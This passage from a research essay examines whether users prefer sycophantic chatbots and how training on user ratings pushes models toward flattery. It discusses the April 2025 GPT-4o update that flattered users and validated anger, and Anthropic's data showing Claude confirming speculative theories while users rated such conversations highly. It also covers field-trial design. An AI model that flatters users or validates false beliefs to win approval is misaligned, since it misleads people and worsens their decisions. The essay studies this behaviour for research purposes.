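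The same preference could produce both results. Suppose satisfaction peaks at some rate of agreement and falls with the square of the distance from that peak. On the test of stated views described earlier, the objective persona agreed 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the hard-sycophantic persona 89.5%. If users are equally satisfied with the last two, the peak must lie halfway between them, at about 81%. Each is then 9 points from the peak, while the objective persona is 26 points away, so its loss of satisfaction is about eight times as large. Three personas can't establish the shape of the curve, but this example shows how users could be much less satisfied with a candid adviser without being more satisfied with one that flatters them more than the default does.

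People could also have preferred a more agreeable persona without the ratings showing it. Naveed and Fain's default model averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a higher score. This is less of a problem in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people also said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. If anything, they were slightly less likely to want the more sycophantic one.

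### Disagreement or tone?

People may have liked Naveed and Fain's objective persona less because it was brief and gave little praise. It was also instructed to flag flawed assumptions "even when not asked", which someone who wanted to chat about the four-day week might find tiresome even if they welcomed disagreement.

Two other experiments suggest that disagreement itself lowers ratings. Cheng's first scripted experiment varied tone separately from the verdict, so the 0.64-point advantage for sycophantic replies can't be due to a friendlier tone. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots the same instructions about tone and style, and more than half of users still chose the sycophantic one. However, removing validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies may have made them sound colder.

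Cinoo Lee, one of Cheng's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that making the delivery more neutral "made no difference", and that what mattered was "what the AI tells you about your actions". That fairly describes how the replies affected people's view of the conflict, but it is too strong as a claim about their approval of the adviser, because tone slightly affected how much they trusted it. More courteous criticism could probably recover some of the approval an adviser loses by being candid, but these results give little reason to expect it to recover all of it.

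### Personal and technical questions

Users rated agreeable assistants higher in the experiments on personal conflicts, but not in Bo's programming tasks or Conlon and Schwardmann's economic ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that people want comfort after a quarrel but useful advice on a technical problem.

Bo and colleagues provide the more useful comparison, because their less sycophantic chatbot corrected people, as the less agreeable assistants did in some of the studies on personal matters. Students noticed that their program improved more with this chatbot, and they felt more engaged in the task. They could also judge the advice partly by whether their program ran better. But with only 24 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for either chatbot.

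The topic can't fully explain the preference, because people discussing plastic bans and content moderation, which aren't personal problems, also gave the objective persona lower ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the preference for the sycophantic chatbot didn't vary significantly with the subject people chose, although all of the subjects were personal. Testing the explanation properly would require offering the same assistants for both personal and impersonal questions.

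In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot showed no sign of changing their minds about it as they gained experience of its advice. They kept finding their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral chatbot did, and they felt increasingly understood over the 12 sessions. But three weeks may be too short to discover that a decision, such as ending a friendship, was a mistake.

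### How ratings become training

A company that only read its users' ratings could ignore a misleading one. The problem is greater when ratings help determine how the next model behaves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, and OpenAI describe the main steps, which work roughly as follows:

1. People judge replies, for example by choosing the better of two or by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
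2. The company trains a preference model on such judgments. This is a second model that predicts which replies people will like.
3. The chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, and the preference model and other reward signals score them. Other signals might reward correct or safe answers.
4. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring replies and less likely to write low-scoring ones. This is called reinforcement learning.

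If people tend to prefer agreement, the preference model learns to predict that, and the chatbot learns to agree, whether or not anyone intends it. Because people judge replies before seeing the consequences, a reply that pleases the user today can earn a high score even if it leads to a bad loan next month.

How much this matters depends on the weight of each signal. Suppose the shop owner could receive a frank reply or a flattering one. The main reward signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

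| Weight on user feedback | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training switches from favouring the frank reply to favouring the flattering one once user feedback makes up more than a third of the training signal. A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic just by giving user feedback more weight, even if users' preferences and its measure of accuracy stayed the same.

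### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI thinks something like this happened with GPT-4o. The company had prepared several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

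In its live comparison before the launch, OpenAI looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how much they used ChatGPT. The results seemed positive, as did those of most of the company's standard tests. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and the staff who tried the model by hand had no explicit instruction to look for it. Some testers still reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

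OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Over the next two days, it became clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

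This is the best-known case of user approval misleading a company, but it is weaker evidence about what users like than it first appears. The new version also had other improvements, and people may have liked those rather than the flattery. That would make the live comparison consistent with the experiments in which more sycophancy didn't raise approval. OpenAI also gives no figures for how much better the new version did and doesn't separate the effect of the feedback signal from that of the other changes.

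OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a model's launch, even when live comparisons look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has compared ratings with what happened in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues had a model classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a user might lose their independent judgment. A user could come to believe something false, let Claude decide what was right or important, or let it make a personal decision, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

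Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. These figures count conversations that could have had such an effect, not confirmed harm. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs. For example, Claude answered speculative theories with words such as "CONFIRMED".

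To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025:

| Type of risk | Share of thumbs-up when the risk was moderate or severe | Share of thumbs-up when the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
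| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and still rated the conversations well.

The drop in ratings among users who acted on Claude's advice is partly a result of how the researchers identified those users. They often relied on expressions of regret, and someone who regrets a conversation will naturally rate it lower. A user who sent Claude's message and was happy with the result would be harder to spot. The table is therefore weak evidence that people like bad advice until they act on it. The finding on false beliefs is more informative, because it shows that ratings may not reflect a harm the user hasn't noticed.

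The study is also observational. Nobody randomly assigned users to a more or less agreeable Claude, so we don't know how the same people would have rated a franker reply. People who ask for a verdict on their partner may be unusually grateful for any clear answer, and people who rate replies may differ from those who don't. The researchers did check whether the pattern merely reflected the topics people discussed, and found it was consistent across topics.

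Sycophancy explains only part of the findings. Many users asked Claude to tell them what to do or to write a message for them, and it did. Claude can please users this way and take over their work without agreeing with anything false, just as a tutor can by giving a pupil the answers to her homework. Anthropic therefore considers reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would transfer users' preferences to the chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over the user's judgment, and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model to select the highest-rated reply from increasingly large sets of these replies. If the preference model had rated the risky replies higher, their share of the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed.

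The preference model didn't reward risky replies as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and some replies counted as risky were direct answers to questions about values. Such answers aren't always bad advice. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, which may have offset some of the appeal of agreement. OpenAI said its trouble came after it had added users' clicks as a separate reward.

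## Measurement errors and the design of a decisive field trial

Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether an adviser helped them, but studies that use better measures can still contain measurement errors large enough to reverse their conclusions. A trial of agreeable advice in people's real lives would have to avoid those errors and also deal with problems that short online experiments rarely face.

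### Errors that can reverse a conclusion

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would apologize after a quarrel, but didn't check whether they did. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who talk to a critical assistant say they will apologize, and 20 do. Of every 100 who talk to an agreeable one, 45 say they will and 25 do, perhaps because they feel less defensive. In this invented example, if we measured only intentions, we would wrongly conclude that the critical assistant led to more apologies.

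Hypothetical choices have a similar weakness, even when the right people make them. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions. The employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw one of two fixed AI recommendations, and could then change their allocation. 81% did, and about 37% of the difference between the aggressive and conservative recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. If the aggressive recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into shares, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 points. But no real savings were moved, and people who have to log in and fill out a form may never do it. Researchers can avoid this error by recording whether people actually transfer the money, make the purchase or apologize.

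Another error is to choose a task because it shows an effect. Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, calls this "g-hacking", short for game-hacking. A researcher tries several tasks, keeps the one that gives the desired result, and presents it as typical. For example, a team that had piloted all 30 of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks but published only the one about coffee, where choices diverged, would have misleadingly reported that chatbots drive people apart.

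Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this by using a list that another team had assembled. Niederle also recommends drawing tasks at random from a defined set, because a whole field can end up reusing one carefully chosen example. More than 30% of the experiments on one inconsistency in how people choose between gambles used the same numbers as a famous 1979 paper. With other numbers, the effect was smaller and sometimes reversed. Field trials carry the same risk if researchers pilot in several towns and continue only where the pilot "worked". Researchers can reduce that risk by drawing the towns at random.

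AI graders may favour writing that resembles their own, and the OpenAI model that graded the emails in Naveed and Fain's experiment may have done so. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias by having models from four families make 9,312 judgments comparing answers. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. In more than half of the pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

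The bias in the email experiment was probably smaller, because people wrote the emails themselves. It would also cancel out in comparisons between personas if people borrowed equally from each persona's wording. But if they copied more phrases from the candid persona, their emails might score higher for their familiar style, which could be mistaken for a benefit of candour.

One remedy is to score the options before anyone chooses. In the experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), five sepsis experts agreed on a quality score for every possible treatment before the researchers recruited any physicians. Researchers can't score essays and emails this way, but they can have people check a sample of the AI's grades. Maier and colleagues had a research assistant independently code 10% of their conversations, and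 dropped five measures on which the AI and the research assistant agreed too little.

Splitting people into groups by something that happened after random assignment can also mislead. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians gave up right answers far more often when they thought a passage supported the AI's wrong one. In the published counts, physicians had rated a passage as supportive in 15 of the 17 cases where they switched and 8 of the 31 where they didn't. The passages may have misled them. But the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged its sources more generously, which would also fit the counts.

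Chanda and colleagues call these estimates "imprecise and observational" and propose separately varying whether the answer is correct and how good the evidence is. Grouping participants by something measured before random assignment, as the Kenyan business trial did with earlier performance, avoids the problem.

### When a null result means no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is negligible, especially in a small study. To show that, researchers need an equivalence test.

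To test whether two treatments are equivalent, researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, before they see the data. They then test whether the data rule out a harm as large as the margin and, separately, a benefit that large. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can call the treatments equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on either side of zero.

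In the email experiment, final scores were 0.04 points higher with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the baseline, and the published figures imply a 90% interval of about −0.09 to +0.16. That is enough to show the two personas are equivalent within a margin of 0.2 points, but not within 0.1, because the data don't rule out a benefit of that size. Equivalence within 0.2 points isn't very meaningful, since the emails improved by only 0.3 points on average. A persona could remove two thirds of that improvement and still count as equivalent.

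Researchers who only want to know whether something does harm can use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss is smaller than a chosen margin. Chanda and colleagues used one, with a margin of one percentage point, to check that adding source citations did not make their models less accurate. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.2, so the data ruled out a loss of a full point.

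### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 60% of people decide correctly with a candid assistant and 55% with an agreeable one. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.60 − 0.55)² ≈ 1,530

Detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of five would require roughly four times as many people, or 6,080 per arm. With only 200 per arm, the trial would detect a true five-point difference about 17% of the time. The observed gap would have to be nearly 10 points to reach significance, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least about twice the true effect.

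A trial can use fewer participants if it records what people would have done without advice. Maier and colleagues asked people in the two advice groups for an initial donation. Judging from their published statistics, it accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations, so adjusting for it improves precision about as much as tripling the sample. The improvement would be smaller for an outcome measured months later, when many other things have affected it.

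Assigning whole classes or clinics to an assistant makes the trial larger, because people in the same group tend to have similar results. The required sample grows by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and ρ runs from 0, when members of a group are no more alike than strangers, to 1, when they all have the same result. At ρ = 1, a class of 25 tells us no more than one pupil. The table shows what this does to the 1,530 people per arm, using illustrative values of ρ:

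| What researchers assign | *m* | ρ | Factor | People per arm | Groups per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 | – | 1 | 1,530 | – |
| Classes | 25 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 5,200 | 208 |
| Small clinics | 100 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 4,560 | 46 |
| Large clinics | 1,000 | 0.02 | 21 | 32,100 | 32 |

Enrolling ten times as many patients per clinic reduces the number of clinics needed only from 46 to 32. Adding clinics usually helps more than adding patients. The Kenyan clinic trial had 9,691 patients but randomized only 103 clinicians, who treated about 94 patients each. If ρ were 0.02 there too, the trial would be about as informative as one that randomized 3,400 patients individually.

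### Problems outside the laboratory

More than a billion people use AI, so many participants will already have a chatbot on their phones. Suppose 30% of the people in the candid arm take their decision to an agreeable chatbot instead. A true difference of 5 points between the arms would shrink to 3.5, and the trial would need about twice as many people to detect it. Banning other chatbots isn't enough, because people may ignore the ban. Chanda and colleagues told physicians not to consult outside resources but had no way to check whether they complied. A better approach is to make the assigned assistant more useful than the free alternatives, for example by connecting it to the person's own accounts, and to ask participants regularly what else they used. The main analysis should still compare everyone by the arm they were assigned to, because people who follow the rules may differ from those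 who don't.

Participants may also talk to each other. If a shop owner with a candid assistant warns her neighbour about a bad loan, the neighbour's agreeable assistant will look less harmful than it is. Competition can have the opposite effect, because one shop's better decision may take customers from the shop next door and exaggerate the difference between them. Researchers can reduce both problems by recruiting people who live far apart, or by assigning everyone in a market to the same assistant, which requires a larger sample.

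People are likely to abandon an adviser they dislike, which can make a trial show an effect where none exists. Suppose 60% of owners in both arms would decide correctly, but a fifth of those with the candid assistant leave the study after it criticises their plans. If only 30% of those who leave would have decided correctly, the share among those who remain is 67.5%. The candid assistant then appears 7.5 percentage points better even though it helped nobody. Researchers can avoid this error by continuing to measure people's outcomes after they stop using the assistant, preferably from records that don't rely on survey responses. If some outcomes are still missing, researchers can report how much the result would change under the worst plausible assumptions about them.

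An update during the trial could also make the default assistant more agreeable, as an April 2025 update did to ChatGPT. Researchers can prevent this by running a fixed version on their own computers. Chanda and colleagues required a model that could be run locally, partly because clinics handling patient data would need to do the same. But after a year, a fixed model may be well behind what people use. Researchers who want to keep up should update every arm on the same day and send the assistants the same test messages each week to check that they still differ in agreeableness.

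### A trial of one real decision

The shop owner's problem would suit a full trial if the decision were smaller than opening a second branch. The participants could be owners deciding whether to spend up to $3,000 on equipment or stock in the next two months. An accounting-software company could help recruit them from across a country. Few would know each other, so the researchers could assign them individually. The software could supply data on their spending and profits if they agreed.

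The trial would work as follows:

1. Each owner describes the purchase, shares recent accounts, and says which way she is leaning and how confident she is. She also gives probabilities for several events that the records will later settle, such as whether next month's sales will exceed this month's.
2. Three business advisers judge from this file whether she should buy. They do so before the random assignment, so they can't favour any arm.
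3. The researchers randomly assign her to a default, candid or agreeable assistant, or to no advice. All three assistants use the same model and receive the same file. Owners without advice spend a similar amount of time writing about their decision.
4. Half of the owners in the candid arm and half in the agreeable arm get a warm, complimentary tone, and the others get a plain one. The tone doesn't affect the assistant's verdict on the purchase.
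5. After the conversations, she states her confidence and probabilities again. The accounts show whether she bought.
6. Six and twelve months later, the researchers compare profits and score the probabilities. They also give her a new case to judge without help, which measures learning.

The main outcome is whether the owner's choice matches the advisers' verdict. The main comparisons are between the agreeable arm and each of the other three. Testing three comparisons requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the sample to about 2,040 per arm, or 8,160 in total. If the researchers expect to lose 15% of owners, they should recruit 9,600. This sample could also detect a difference in profits of about 0.1 SD, which provides a check on the quality of the advisers' verdicts.

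Varying tone requires no extra owners, because each owner in the candid and agreeable arms contributes to both the tone comparison and the agreement comparison. Testing whether praise changes the effect of agreement, as it did for trust in the self-driving-car study, would take about four times as many owners.

The results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Agreeable arm chooses worse than no advice | Agreeable advice harms this kind of decision |
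| Agreeable arm chooses better than no advice but worse than the candid arm | Agreeable advice helps, but less than it could |
| Agreeable and candid arms pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin | Agreement has little effect on which option people choose |
| Candid arm chooses better than the default arm | Making ordinary chatbots franker would improve these decisions |
| Candid arm chooses worse than no advice | People give up good plans too easily when an assistant objects |
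| Warm tone leads to worse choices than plain tone | Praise does harm apart from agreement |
| Choices are equivalent, but confidence exceeds accuracy by more in the agreeable arm | Agreement mainly damages calibration |
| The interval includes both no effect and a five-point loss | The trial can't settle the question |

The researchers should also report results separately for owners whose initial leaning matched the advisers' verdict and those whose leaning didn't. Agreement would probably cause most of its harm in the second group. The trial's results might not apply to medicine or marriage. Niederle points out that the rich setting of a field experiment makes it good at measuring an effect in that setting, but makes the result harder to interpret and apply elsewhere.

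### Ethical limits

Researchers have so far protected participants mostly by keeping the stakes low. Naveed and Fain limited discussions to topics they considered harmless and programmed the chatbot not to discuss anything else. Cheng and colleagues kept to fairly minor conflicts. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude the decisions in which flattery could do the most damage.

A field trial should exclude anyone who could lose a home or a livelihood by choosing badly. Every assistant, including the agreeable one, should warn about fraud, illegality and danger. An independent board should check the results as they come in and stop the agreeable arm if it is clearly causing losses. The agreeable assistant should also be no more sycophantic than popular chatbots, so that it doesn't expose people to a risk they wouldn't meet elsewhere. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot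 would not meet this requirement, because it was more sycophantic than every model they compared it with. A milder version would probably have a smaller effect, so the trial would need more people to detect it.

Participants need to know that some assistants agree more readily than others, even if they don't know which one they have. This could make them more sceptical than usual. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) describes natural field experiments as studies whose subjects don't know that any study is taking place. Such an experiment would avoid the problem, but giving people flattering advice about their money without their consent would be hard to justify, so it is reasonable to accept some loss of realism.

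The researchers should tell owners which assistant they had soon after the decision, not a year later, and offer everyone the same review by a human adviser. Some owners might then return the equipment or change their plans, which would make later profits harder to interpret, but the researchers would already have recorded the main outcome.

A trial with only the default and candid assistants would raise fewer ethical concerns, because nobody who already uses a chatbot would get a more flattering one than usual. At the usual 5% significance threshold, it would need complete outcomes from about 3,060 owners. It could show whether making today's chatbots franker improves decisions, but not whether agreeable advice is worse than none.
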